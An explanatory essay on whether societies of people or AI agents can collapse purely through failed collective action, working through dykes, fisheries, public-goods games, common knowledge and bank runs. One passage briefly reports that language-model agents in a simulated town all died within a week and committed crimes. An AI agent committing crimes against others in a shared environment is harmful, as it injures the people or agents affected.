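# Whether a society of people or of AI agents can fail only because it cannot organise collective action

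## What it would mean for a society to fail only for want of collective action

Collective action is action by several members of a group towards a result they share. Examples include a town building a sea wall, workers striking for higher wages, and the owners of fishing boats agreeing to leave enough fish to breed. Groups often miss such results even though every member wants them, and philosophers, economists and political scientists have long studied why. David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, but a thousand people almost certainly can't. The loss is usually small, such as a meadow left undrained. The question here is whether a whole society can be ruined this way, with no invader, tyrant or hopeless shortage to blame, because members who would all rather have survived never acted together. The society may consist of people or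 of AI agents, which researchers have begun to place in shared simulated worlds and leave running for days.

In an invented example, ten households live below a dyke with a weak stretch that everyone knows the winter storms will break. Repairing it takes a week's work from six households. Five achieve nothing, because the tide washes out an unfinished repair, and a seventh adds nothing. Staying dry is worth 100 to each household, and doing the week's work reduces that by 10. If six households work, they get 90 each and the other four get 100 each. If nobody works, everyone gets 0, so any household would much rather be one of the six than be flooded.

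And yet the week may well pass with nobody on the dyke. A household's work makes a difference only if exactly five others turn out. Suppose it guesses that each of its nine neighbours will turn out with some probability, independently of the rest. The arithmetic then goes like this:

| Chance that each neighbour turns out | Chance that exactly five of the nine do | Expected gain from working |
|---|---|---|
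| 20% | 1.7% | −8.3 |
| 50% | 24.6% | +14.6 |
| 90% | 0.7% | −9.3 |

A household stays in if it expects little of its neighbours, because its week's effort would be wasted, and also if it expects a lot of them, because they will manage without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same problem for voters as the voter's dilemma, in which my vote is futile if few others vote and superfluous if many do.

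The mended dyke is a public good, a benefit that reaches all members whether or not they helped mend it. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is also open to many, but each withdrawal leaves less for the rest. Free riding means leaving others to provide a shared benefit because one receives it anyway. A coordination failure, in the narrow sense, can happen without that motive, when each member would do his part if he expected the others to do theirs, but doesn't expect it. "Collective-action failure" covers both kinds of case, in which members fail to take a joint course that was open to them and that each would have preferred. Some sources use these terms differently. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserves "collective action problem" for cases with conflicting interests, so two friends who miss each other because they misunderstood the meeting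 place have a coordination problem instead. Other writers use "coordination failure" for the whole family.

### Two small games

The dyke example combines free riding with doubt. Game theorists separate the two in two-player games, and their main tool is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member would gain by changing only his own. An equilibrium can be a result that nobody likes. At the dyke, "nobody works" is an equilibrium because a household that went out alone would lose its week for nothing. Any arrangement in which exactly six households work is also an equilibrium, and there are 210 ways to choose the six.

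*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) assigns numerical payoffs to both of the standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or to defect, which means not doing their part. The numbers fit the case of two neighbours, Anna and Ben, who share a muddy lane. If neither works on it, each has a payoff of 2. A day's work by either one adds 2 to each neighbour's payoff and subtracts 3 from the worker's. Each pair of payoffs lists Anna's first.

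| | Ben works | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna works** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna stays home** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben works, Anna gets 4 by staying home and 3 by working. If Ben stays home, she gets 2 by staying home and 1 by working. Staying home is better for her whatever Ben does, so she can decide without knowing anything about him. Ben is in the same position. Both therefore stay home and get 2 each, which is the game's only equilibrium, although each would get 3 if both worked. Talking it over doesn't change the payoffs, because someone who breaks a promise to work still gets 4 if the other keeps it.

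The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Nobody gains by cheating in a stag hunt. If Ben hunts stag, Anna does best to hunt stag too, because she gets 4 rather than 3. But if he hunts hare, she gets nothing from hunting stag. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, so Anna's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. She should hunt stag only if she thinks he is more than 75% likely to join her. Skyrms noted that a cautious player hunts hare at even odds. The risk is greater when more hunters are needed. If catching the stag takes ten hunters, and Anna thinks each of the other nine is 90% reliable, the chance that they all come is only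 about 39%. She would have to think each was about 97% reliable before the stag was worth the risk.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma need different remedies. Better information can solve a stag hunt, since a hunter who becomes sure that the others will take part has every reason to join them. A prisoner's dilemma needs different payoffs, and groups usually change those through an institution, meaning a rule that members know and some way of enforcing it. Suppose the village fines each household 15 for staying away from the dyke. If its neighbours have already filled the six places, a household now gets 85 by staying home and 90 by working. If most of its neighbours have stayed home, it loses 15 by staying home and 10 by working. Working now gives the higher payoff in every case. All ten households therefore turn out and four of them waste a week, so a rota would be a better rule.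 Somebody also has to collect the fines, which is itself work on everyone's behalf.

If the players will meet again, a free-riding problem can also become a problem of doubt about whether others will cooperate. Skyrms took the muddy-lane numbers and supposed that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. He let each player choose between never cooperating and a conditional policy of cooperating at first and stopping for good once the other defects. Two players who both follow the conditional policy can expect 7.5 each in total, and two who never cooperate can expect 5 each. If the types meet, the conditional player can expect 4 and the other 7. This is a stag hunt again, because the conditional policy is better against a conditional player (7.5 rather than 7), while never cooperating is better against someone who never cooperates (5 rather than 4). Anna should now follow the conditional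 policy if she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that Ben is following it too. The prospect of later dealings has removed her reason to cheat a reliable partner, but she still doesn't know whether Ben is one. That prospect also doesn't help much with a disaster that comes once, such as a flood that drowns everyone, because there is no later round in which to withhold help from those who shirked.

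### Poorer or destroyed

Collapse here means that a society loses its population or the institutions that made it a society, not just that its members are worse off. A payoff table doesn't show which of these would happen. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the payoffs only rank the outcomes and don't measure how far apart they are. The cell marked "2, 2" could stand for potholes or for famine. Proving that a group is in a prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't, by itself, prove that the group is in danger.

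Most failures of collective action leave a society worse off without destroying it. People who live round a lake fertilise their gardens, and the water turns green. Some patients of a free health service dodge the taxes that pay for it, so the service keeps treating people but has less money than it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding separates cases like these, in which some members contribute and the group produces the good inefficiently, from cases in which the group never produces it at all. Even the second kind needn't be fatal, since plenty of towns do without firework displays. Failing to provide a good ruins a society only if its members cannot live, or go on living as a society, without it. It also matters whether partial contributions bring partial benefits. Half the work on a lane produces half a lane, but if too few households work on a dyke, it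 protects no one.

Higher stakes also give each member more reason to work. Suppose the flood would kill, so that staying dry is worth 1,000 to a household instead of 100. A household that gives each neighbour a 20% chance of turning out can now expect to gain about 6.5 by working, instead of losing 8.3. People whose doubts about their neighbours would keep them from saving their furniture may still act to save their lives, so everyday examples of collective-action failure are weaker evidence about collapse than they look. But if the household puts each neighbour's chance at 10%, or at 90%, it still does better to stay in, even with lives at stake. And in a group of millions, the chance that one member's effort decides the outcome is usually far smaller than in a village.

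### A test for ruin without a culprit

A collapse counts as a case of the kind in question only if it meets four conditions:

1. It was avoidable.
2. All members preferred to avoid it.
3. No bad actor caused it.
4. No member could have escaped it alone.

A failure was avoidable if some joint course of action would have prevented it despite the shocks that came. If the storm would have sent water over even a mended dyke, the households did fail to act together, but that failure didn't cause them to drown. This condition is hard to check in historical cases because it depends on what would have happened if people had acted together.

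The condition on preferences excludes conflicts of interest. If two of the ten households live on the hill and hope to buy the flooded fields cheaply, the village has opponents of the repair and lacks a way to beat them or buy them off. Whether climate change meets the condition may depend on whether the members are nations or individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding classes it as a free rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Among individuals it may not be one, since the harm from what old and rich people burn falls mainly on younger and future poor people, and the old and rich would not have been better off for holding back. The members needn't agree on terms, however. Every household at the dyke would prefer the six to be other households. Thomas Hobbes thought that everyone gains from having some sovereign,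 but people can still go to war over which one. Such a quarrel can meet the condition so long as each side would prefer the other's plan to ruin.

A bad actor is a member or outsider who seeks the group's ruin, or who knowingly harms others for gain in breach of its rules. If a bad actor is at work, an attack or a theft explains at least part of the collapse. A household that skips the repair week is only a free rider. The philosopher Philip Pettit described a more harmful figure, the foul-dealer, whose defection leaves those who cooperated worse off than if nobody had. His example is the one party that keeps its weapons when all the others have disarmed. The line between free riders and bad actors depends on the rules. Taking as many fish as one can from an open lake is free riding, but doing so secretly after the village has set a quota is poaching.

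The last condition excludes cases where each member fails separately. If ten households drowned because each forgot to use the sound boat in its yard, their problem was not a lack of cooperation. This issue seldom arises with people, since most would use the boat, but it arises immediately with language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model repeatedly observes, decides and acts through tools. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built each agent as a reasoning loop with a catalogue of more than 120 tools, three kinds of memory and an assigned role. Euronews (2026) reported that all ten agents in one of the simulated towns were dead within seven days, with only two crimes committed. Whether that was a failure of collective action depends on whether each agent could have kept itself alive.

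### What "only" claims

A society fails only for want of collective action if, in the circumstances its members faced, their failure to act together was enough to ruin them without any further defect. Other things can still be among the causes, as water is in any flood. If a village's landlord had sold the spades, or its people believed the dyke was sound, their failure to act together was at most one contributing cause beside another. Mistaken beliefs are harder to rule out, because a village that empties its lake because nobody thought ahead can meet all four conditions and look, from outside, much like one that saw the end coming and couldn't stop. A collapse that meets the conditions is therefore a candidate for this kind of failure, but we still need to find out what the members understood.

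Scholars disagree about whether a failure of collective action is ever enough by itself to make a society fail. In the view associated with the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, free riding is enough, because members who understand their own interest will not contribute to a shared good, or will deplete a shared resource, unless their incentives change. Others argue that mutual doubt is enough even when no member wants to cheat, and they cite bank runs and laboratory games in which one player's low effort lowers everyone's result. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared natural resources support the more hopeful view that groups normally organise, and that when a group fails to organise there must be some further cause.

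After a flood, an investigator's questions would depend on which of these views they held. Someone persuaded by Olson would ask what a household stood to lose by staying at home. Someone who blames doubt would ask what each household had expected of the other nine, and whether ringing a bell on the Monday morning might have brought them all out. A follower of Ostrom would ask why ten neighbours who could see the broken dyke, and had weeks to talk about it, had not drawn up a rota.

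## The view that free riding is enough

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people will not further an interest they share, even if they all agree on what it is and how to reach it, unless their group is small or something forces or rewards them to act. He was replying to many social scientists of the early 1960s, who took it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it much as one person acts on his own.

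Olson took the competitive market as his model. The firms in an industry all want a higher price, and they could get one if they all produced less. But a firm that cut only its own output would sell less at almost the same price. Each firm therefore produces as much as is profitable for it, the price falls, and they all earn less. Olson thought that a worker deciding whether to pay union dues was in the same position. The worker bears the whole cost of his dues, which make no visible difference to the union, and he benefits from the other members' dues whether or not he pays.

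This argument seems to leave out loyalty. Olson replied that although patriotism is a powerful motive and nearly everyone gains from law and order, no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary contributions. States rely on taxes instead, which is good evidence that goodwill alone doesn't pay for an army. But because states can tax, very large groups do regularly get the shared goods they need. Anyone who thinks free riding is enough to ruin a society therefore has to explain why that society had no similar way to make its members contribute.

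### Shares, costs and numbers

In Olson's model, a member of a group gains by providing a shared good alone if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, C is its cost, and F is the fraction of V that goes to that member. This is the same as saying that F is greater than C/V. At the dyke of the ten households, V is 1,000, since staying dry is worth 100 to each household, and C is 60, for six weeks of work at 10 a week. F is 10% for each household and C/V is 6%, so one household would gain by doing all six weeks of work itself. It can't, because the tide washes out the repair unless six households finish it together.

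Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain from the collective good even after paying for all of it. He expected such a group to get some of the good, but too little, because the member who pays stops when the next improvement costs more than it is worth to him alone. He also expected the largest member to pay more than its share while smaller members benefited for free, and suggested that this might explain complaints about who pays for NATO.

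The other extreme is what Olson called the latent group, which is so large that nobody is affected by whether a particular member contributes. He thought such a group was certain to fail unless its members faced coercion or some separate inducement. In many groups between the two extremes, nobody would provide the whole good alone, but people notice who has contributed, and a member who sees that his refusal might lead the others to stop may decide to keep contributing. The village is one of these groups, since all ten households can see who is out with a spade. Olson's theory gives no definite answer for them, so it doesn't predict that the village floods.

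Larger groups do worse in Olson's account partly because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, which also makes it less likely that a few members will gain enough to pay for everyone. Organising also costs more, since there are more people to find and bargain with. But the smaller fraction matters less if the total benefit grows with the group. If ten more households settle below the dyke and the repair still costs 60, each household's fraction falls to 5%, but the cost as a share of the total benefit (C/V) falls to 3%, because the same dyke now protects twenty households. Each household would still get 100 from the repair, so any one of them would gain even by paying for all of it. Olson conceded in a footnote that one person might go on providing a cheap good while millions joined the group. He thought the case trivial in practice because the goods that large groups want usually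 cost far more than they are worth to any one member, which is a reasonable assumption for armies and sea walls.

Olson's solution is a selective incentive, a penalty or reward that depends on whether the individual member has contributed, such as the fine for staying away from the dyke. A group might instead try a conditional pledge, in which everyone promises to pay if everyone else does. Olson expected this to fail too, because every member's signature is essential, so any member can refuse to sign until the others bribe him. His objection is weaker when the good is survival, since someone who holds out too long drowns with the rest. But the haggling could easily use up the time a village has before the storms.

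### Ten players and a tripled pot

According to Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name fits the public-goods game, which economists use to study the argument. Suppose that ten players each start with 10 units and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put nothing in. Each unit contributed returns 0.3 to every player, so the giver loses 0.7 while the other nine gain 2.7 between them.

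| Other players who give all 10 | A player's total if he keeps his 10 | His total if he gives his 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 22 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 21 |
| 9 | 37 | 30 |

In every row, a player gets 7 more by keeping than by giving. Ten self-interested players therefore all keep, and finish with 10 each, when they would have had 30 each if all had given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Olson's logic as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and this game is the muddy lane with ten neighbours instead of two. Group size matters here, as Olson thought, because a larger group splits each tripled unit into smaller parts. With only two players, each would get back 1.5 for every unit they gave, so both would give everything. Three players would each get back 1 for every unit they gave, and so break even on giving.

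However, the players in this game end the day with what they had in the morning, and the only damage is the gains they missed.

### Too many boats

A fishery can do worse than that, because fishing uses up something that already existed. A fishery also attracts newcomers. Olson observed that a group sharing the cost of a lobby usually welcomes new members, whereas firms in a market want their rivals gone, because what one firm sells another can't. Fishermen are like the firms, but on the open sea they can't keep anyone out.

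Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing happens because the sea yields no economic rent. Rent means the surplus left after paying boats, labour and other inputs what they could earn elsewhere. The history *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* describes his model as a few equations that relate the cost and revenue of fishing to the amount of effort.

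Suppose, for illustration, that when n boats fish a bay year after year, each lands 100 − n tonnes a year and the stock settles at (100 − n)% of its unfished size. Running a boat costs as much as 20 tonnes of fish will fetch. Forty boats would be best for the fishermen as a group. Each would land 60 tonnes and clear 40 after costs, for a total surplus of 1,600 tonnes, and the stock would stay at 60%. But the owner of a forty-first boat would clear 39 tonnes, and he has no reason to count the tonne that each of the other forty boats would lose. Boats keep arriving until there are eighty, each landing 20 tonnes and just covering its costs. Together they land 1,600 tonnes, compared with 2,400 for forty boats. The surplus is gone and the stock has fallen to 20%.

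Gordon's reasoning explains why fishermen stay poor, but it doesn't imply that the fish disappear, because boats stop coming once fish are too scarce to pay for the trip. If better engines cut the cost of running a boat to 5 tonnes, ninety-five boats would come and the stock would fall to 5%. A rise in the price of rare fish would have a similar effect. The boats would keep coming until the last fish had gone only if fishing cost nothing.

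Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, drew a much darker conclusion from similar reasoning. A herdsman who puts another animal on an open pasture keeps all the proceeds and bears only a fraction of the damage from its grazing. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin wrote that people in this position are "free only to bring on universal ruin", and that they escape by agreeing to coerce one another. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) pointed out that the argument was not new. Hardin credited it to lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, and economists usually credit its modern form to Gordon and Anthony Scott.

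Hardin later restricted the claim to an "unmanaged commons". In Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that such a commons inevitably ends in ruin if wealth is limited and desires are unlimited. If everyone shows restraint except one person, that person gains at the others' expense. Some of the others then see that they are losing out and try to get their share before their competitors do. The first person to abandon restraint isn't a bad actor on the four-part test, because an unmanaged commons has no rule for him to break. If he lives off the same pasture, he would also prefer that it survive.

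Economists have criticised Hardin's essay for different reasons. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected that other economists had confused common property with resources anyone could use freely, although institutions based on common property had helped manage resources since prehistory. Karpoff (2021) called the essay conceptually flawed and preferred the older literature on property rights, including Gordon's work. On the question of collapse, Hardin's word "inevitably" is too strong. Gordon's boats stop with a fifth of the fish still in the bay, so Hardin's herdsmen would continue until no grass was left only if something further were true of their pasture.

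### Competition as a general threat

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) extended the argument from pastures to almost every kind of competition. He discussed what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors are all trying to get more of one thing and any of them can get ahead by sacrificing something else they all value. Once one does, the others have to follow or lose. When they have all made the same sacrifice, nobody is ahead any longer and everyone is worse off.

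His essay gives fourteen examples, by Zvi's count in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. Some are close to Olson's argument, such as the fishermen who don't use filters that would benefit them all, because they can't punish anyone who goes without. Others are much stranger. In one, rats multiply until the only survivors are those that do nothing but compete and consume. People now apply the same idea to companies racing to build AI.

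The rat example adds selection, which Olson's argument lacks. A player who contributes in the public-goods game ends up poorer than the rest but still plays the next round. Rats that spend their time on anything except competing die out, so the population can lose something that most of its members would have wanted to keep. But the population itself need not die out, and in this example many rats remain at the end.

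Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that people who were only 95% selfish would do far better. If being 95% selfish means valuing a unit in someone else's hands at 5% of a unit in one's own, it isn't enough in the ten-player game. A player who gives a unit loses 0.7 and brings the others 2.7, so he would have to value their gains at about 26% of his own. But in a group of a thousand whose organiser multiplied contributions by 20, 5% would just suffice. Goods that keep a society alive may well be worth twenty times what people put into them, so a little kindness could help most where the danger is greatest. Olson admitted that altruists might act for their group but thought this of little practical importance. And if selection works as it does among the rats, the kind members disappear first.

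Coercion would remove the need for kindness, but it risks tyranny. In a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander describes political life as a trade-off between discoordination and tyranny, since a central authority able to coordinate everything might turn out to be a Stalin. People who see the need for a manager may therefore still leave a commons unmanaged because they fear tyranny.

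### What turns a loss into ruin

The public-goods game becomes deadly if the units are food and each player needs 20 of them to survive the winter. If all ten players keep what they have, each has 10 units and they all die, although each would have had 30 if all had given.

The danger doesn't change the players' minds, unlike the higher stakes that swayed some of the households at the dyke. Giving never saves the giver, however many of the others give. If none of the other nine gives, a player dies whether he keeps his food or not. If four or five of them give everything, he lives if he keeps his own (with 22 or 25 units) and dies if he gives it away (with 15 or 18). If six or more give, he lives either way and has more to eat if he keeps his food.

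This is ruin by free riding alone, and it passes the four-part test. The players could have avoided it, all of them preferred to, nobody broke a rule, and no player could have saved himself. Trust wouldn't have helped, because a player who was certain that the other nine would give would still have kept his food. But the result depends on the players not caring about each other at all. A player who expects three others to give will die whatever he does, but he could save the six who kept by giving, and he would do so if he cared about them even slightly.

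In the game, the threshold is the amount each player needs for himself, and giving always leaves him with less. The dyke's threshold was the work needed to repair it, and a household whose work completed the repair saved itself. Free riding therefore can't be the whole explanation if the village floods.

A society can also be ruined by depleting a stock that doesn't recover. Players who do badly in one round of the ordinary public-goods game can start afresh in the next, but a fleet that overfishes this year leaves fewer fish to breed for the next. Even that needn't be fatal if a small stock grows back fast. But the stock may not recover if too few fish remain to find mates, or if rain washes the soil off a bare pasture. The society must also have nothing else to live on, because a fishing village can survive the loss of its fish if its people can take up farming.

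### The fish war

Gordon's boat owners look only at this year's profit. In 1980 the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman asked what happens when rival fishers think ahead. In their model, which economists call the fish war, an unfished sea holds a stock of 1. Each season the fishers take their catches, and the amount they leave, s, grows to s raised to the power a by the next season, where a is a growth exponent between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the next stock is the square root of what they leave, so leaving 0.25 gives 0.5. Each fisher cares about the logarithm of his catch, so doubling a small catch is worth as much to him as doubling a large one. He values the next season at a fraction b of the present one, called the discount factor.

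For given catches by the others, a fisher does best when the last fish he takes is worth as much to him as it would be if he left it to breed. In equilibrium this works out neatly. He wants the water to hold, after everyone has fished, ab/(1 − ab) fish for every fish that he himself has caught. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, that is about 0.9 of a fish. Managers acting for all the fishers jointly would leave 0.9 of a fish for every fish that anyone caught. Ten rivals with equal catches leave 0.9 for every ten, since each is thinking only of his own. For n rivals, the share of the stock left in the water each season is

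ab / (n − (n − 1)ab)

and with a = 0.5 the stock eventually settles at a level equal to that share.

| Who decides | Long-run stock | Total catch per season |
|---|---|---|
| All fishers jointly | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| Two rivals | 0.31 | 0.214 |
| Ten rivals | 0.08 | 0.076 |

Ten rivals end up sharing less than a third of what they could have caught under joint management. They foresee this loss, yet the fish do not die out. Greater patience hardly helps, because even if the fishers valued next season as much as this one, the stock would rise only to about 0.09. A sole owner who valued next season at a tenth of this one would run the stock down to 0.05, so a small stock does not prove that rivalry was to blame.

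The fish survive partly because of how the model makes them grow. A stock of 0.0001 becomes 0.01 in one season, a hundredfold increase, and no real fish population grows that fast when it is nearly gone. If a stock below 0.2 could never recover, the level that two rivals settle for would be safe, but the level that ten settle for would be far too low. We still couldn't conclude from the table that ten rivals would wipe out the fish. Fishers who knew about the limit would have a new reason to hold back as the stock neared it, and if they didn't know about it, their ignorance would be part of why the fish died out.

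### When the future counts

The fishers in this war respond only to the number of fish. Real fishers can also remember who took too many. The folk theorem builds on that possibility. It is a family of results, so called because game theorists knew the idea before anyone published it. Roughly, if players meet repeatedly, can see what the others did, and care enough about the future, self-interest can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

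The ten fishers could use it by agreeing to take the catch that joint managers would choose and to split it equally, which gives each of them 5.25% of the fish every season. If anyone takes more, they all go back to the fish war for good. With b = 0.95, a cheat does best by taking nearly 28% of the fish in a single season, more than five times his quota, but the war then resumes. The model's equations imply that a fisher gains by cheating only if b is below about 0.62, so at 0.95 the agreement is safe by a wide margin. With a thousand fishers, the threshold rises only to about 0.65.

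This is a serious reply to Olson, because it suggests that large numbers don't defeat cooperation by themselves. But it depends on everyone being able to see the cheating. In the model, one fisher among a thousand can take a quarter of the fish in the sea in a season, which everyone would notice. A real boat can carry only a small catch, and a thousand owners who each land a few extra crates can empty the sea of fish without any of them standing out. They then form what Olson calls a latent group, in which nobody responds to what one member does.

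Rivals needn't exhaust a resource even when they make no such threats. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reviewed this theory in *Draining the Energy Commons* for an experiment in which language-model agents shared an energy reserve. They report that Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram (1993) showed that self-interested users don't necessarily deplete the resource at every discount factor, even when they fall short of the best result for the group. They also report that Gerhard Sorger (1998) tied depletion to sufficient impatience. Hardin's ruin is therefore only one possible outcome of self-interest in an open commons.

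Free riding alone can still be enough in a narrower set of circumstances. The loss must be irreversible and reach something that members can't live without. The members must also be unable to punish a defection later, perhaps because the disaster comes only once or because nobody can see who is taking too much. If they just care too little about later years, their impatience causes the ruin at least as much as free riding does. A boat owner who can sell up and invest the money elsewhere may be content to empty the bay, so a fishery ruined by such owners fails the four-part test.

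Olson and Hardin both left room for a remedy. Olson wrote "unless there is coercion", and Hardin came to speak of an unmanaged commons. They leave open why a group facing ruin would fail to set up the coercion or the management, and Ostrom answered Hardin that many groups do set up management. The folk theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that restraint is possible. The fish war remains an equilibrium even when the fishers are patient and can see everything the others catch. A fisher who expects the other nine to fish as hard as they would in a war does best to fish that hard too, though he would keep to his quota if he expected them to keep to theirs.

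## The view that mutual doubt is enough

On the second view of collective-action failure, the expectation that others won't cooperate can ruin a group on its own. A fisher who overfishes only because he expects the others to do so, for example, isn't free riding.

To remove free riding from the dyke example, suppose the repair needs all ten households instead of six. Nobody can now leave the work to the rest, since one absence lets the sea in. Staying dry is still worth 100 to each household and the week's work still costs 10, so a household gains by helping if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all nine others will help. If the neighbours decide independently, each of them must seem at least 77% likely to come. A household that trusts its neighbours less than that stays home, and they may be staying home for the same reason.

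Good will lowers that figure but doesn't remove it. A household that cared about its neighbours' safety as much as its own would value the benefit at 1,000, and would turn out if it thought each neighbour was at least about 60% likely to come. Below that, it would stay at home, because one household digging alone can't keep anyone dry. According to *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, research on human cooperation has concentrated on altruism, in which one person makes a sacrifice to benefit another. The paper distinguishes this from the puzzle of how people manage to act when they could all benefit each other at once.

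### What everyone knows that everyone knows

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that receiving a message isn't enough to bring such people out. He imagined two colleagues, a man and a woman, separated by the crowd on a bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. If the man isn't sure that the woman heard, he stays on the bus. Even if he saw her look up, he may stay on if he doubts that she saw him, because she may then stay on too, unsure whether he heard.

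They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can have common knowledge without working through this endless chain if they can all see each other hear the news.

Private messages can fail even when they all arrive. Suppose ten hunters will each go after a stag only if they are at least 75% sure that the other nine will come. Somebody sends each of them a note naming the morning, and one note in twenty gets lost. A hunter who gets his note sees only a 63% chance that the other nine all got theirs, so he hunts hare instead. Every note arrives about 60% of the time, but even then nobody comes for the stag. The same words shouted across the village square could bring them all out.

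In *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), Chwe described a field study of this effect by Eric Arias, who measured how a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, responded to an audio soap opera against violence towards women. It had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who listened to it at home on a CD player. Attitudes did change when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The study covered one community and measured attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour, but Chwe's argument predicts this contrast.

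The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a focal point. Two people who lose each other in a shop may both go to the main entrance. At the original dyke, where any six households are enough, the six that live nearest the weak stretch might all turn up because they seem the obvious ones, though even an obvious choice can look too risky to make.

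### The weakest link

The best-known evidence of this comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, set out their rules and findings. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and each earned this many dollars per round:

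0.60 + 0.20 × (the group's lowest effort) − 0.10 × (the player's own effort)

| Player's own effort | Group's lowest is 7 | Group's lowest is 4 | Group's lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

A player loses money by free riding in this game. If everyone else chooses 7, a player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of output. Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing 1. Every player does best when all choose 7, which makes that equilibrium about as clear a focal point as a game can have.

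In groups of 14 to 16, the first choices varied widely. The researchers announced the lowest effort after each round, and the players' efforts soon fell. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1. The researchers then made effort free, and 84% chose 7 straight away, rising to 96% by the fifth round, so the players evidently understood the game. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

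Pairs playing for the same payoffs behaved quite differently. Among players who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, while the efforts of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

Larger groups require more trust, which explains much of the difference. A player choosing between 7 and 1 gets 70 cents for certain if he chooses 1. If he chooses 7, he gets $1.30 if everyone else does the same and 10 cents if anyone chooses 1, so he needs to think it more likely than not that everyone else will choose 7. That means thinking a single partner more than 50% likely to choose 7, or each of fourteen others at least 95% likely to. A player with a fixed partner can also hope that choosing high now will encourage her to choose high next time. Myung and Romero (2013) noted that earlier studies of this game had typically found coordination harder in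 larger groups.

But group size does this damage mainly when one person's low effort lowers the result for everyone. In related experiments, van Huyck and his colleagues paid players according to the group's median effort, so a single low choice mattered little. Crawford reported that those groups settled within five or ten rounds at the level of their first median, and didn't fall to the lowest level. Most of them had nine players, so the comparison with groups of 14 to 16 isn't exact.

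The students at the bottom still collected 70 cents a round. If each player needed a dollar a round to stay alive, efforts of 1, 2 and 3 would never pay enough. A player who understood the rules would then have nothing to lose by choosing 4, which pays exactly a dollar if nobody goes lower. If all the players reasoned this way, they would all live. The danger of death made no difference to the self-interested players who hoarded food in the deadly public-goods game, but it would save these players, because caution would no longer protect them. Doubt is therefore more dangerous when each member has some hope of saving himself by holding back.

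### A run on a sound bank

A bank run works like that, since a depositor who withdraws early may save his money. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, models a bank that can fail even though its loans carry no risk. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) gives a numerical example of the model.

A hundred people deposit 1 each, and the bank invests the 100 in loans. A loan of 1 pays back 2 if the bank holds it to the end, but only 1 if the bank calls it in early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank offers everyone a choice of 1.28 early or 1.813 later. Cautious people like this offer because if they need money early they get 1.28, when a loan of their own would have paid back only 1. If just those 25 withdraw early, the bank calls in 32 of its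 loans to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, which is 1.813 for each of the 75 who waited.

A depositor who doesn't need the money early has to guess how many others will withdraw.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment for waiting | Payment for withdrawing early |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 70 | 0.69 | 1.28 |
| 79 or more | 0 | 1.28 until the money runs out |

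A depositor who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw should withdraw as well, even if he doesn't need the money yet. If all 100 expect this, they all withdraw and the bank calls in every loan. The first 78 get their 1.28 and the rest get almost nothing. No borrower defaulted and nobody stole anything, and each depositor was right to run given that the others were running.

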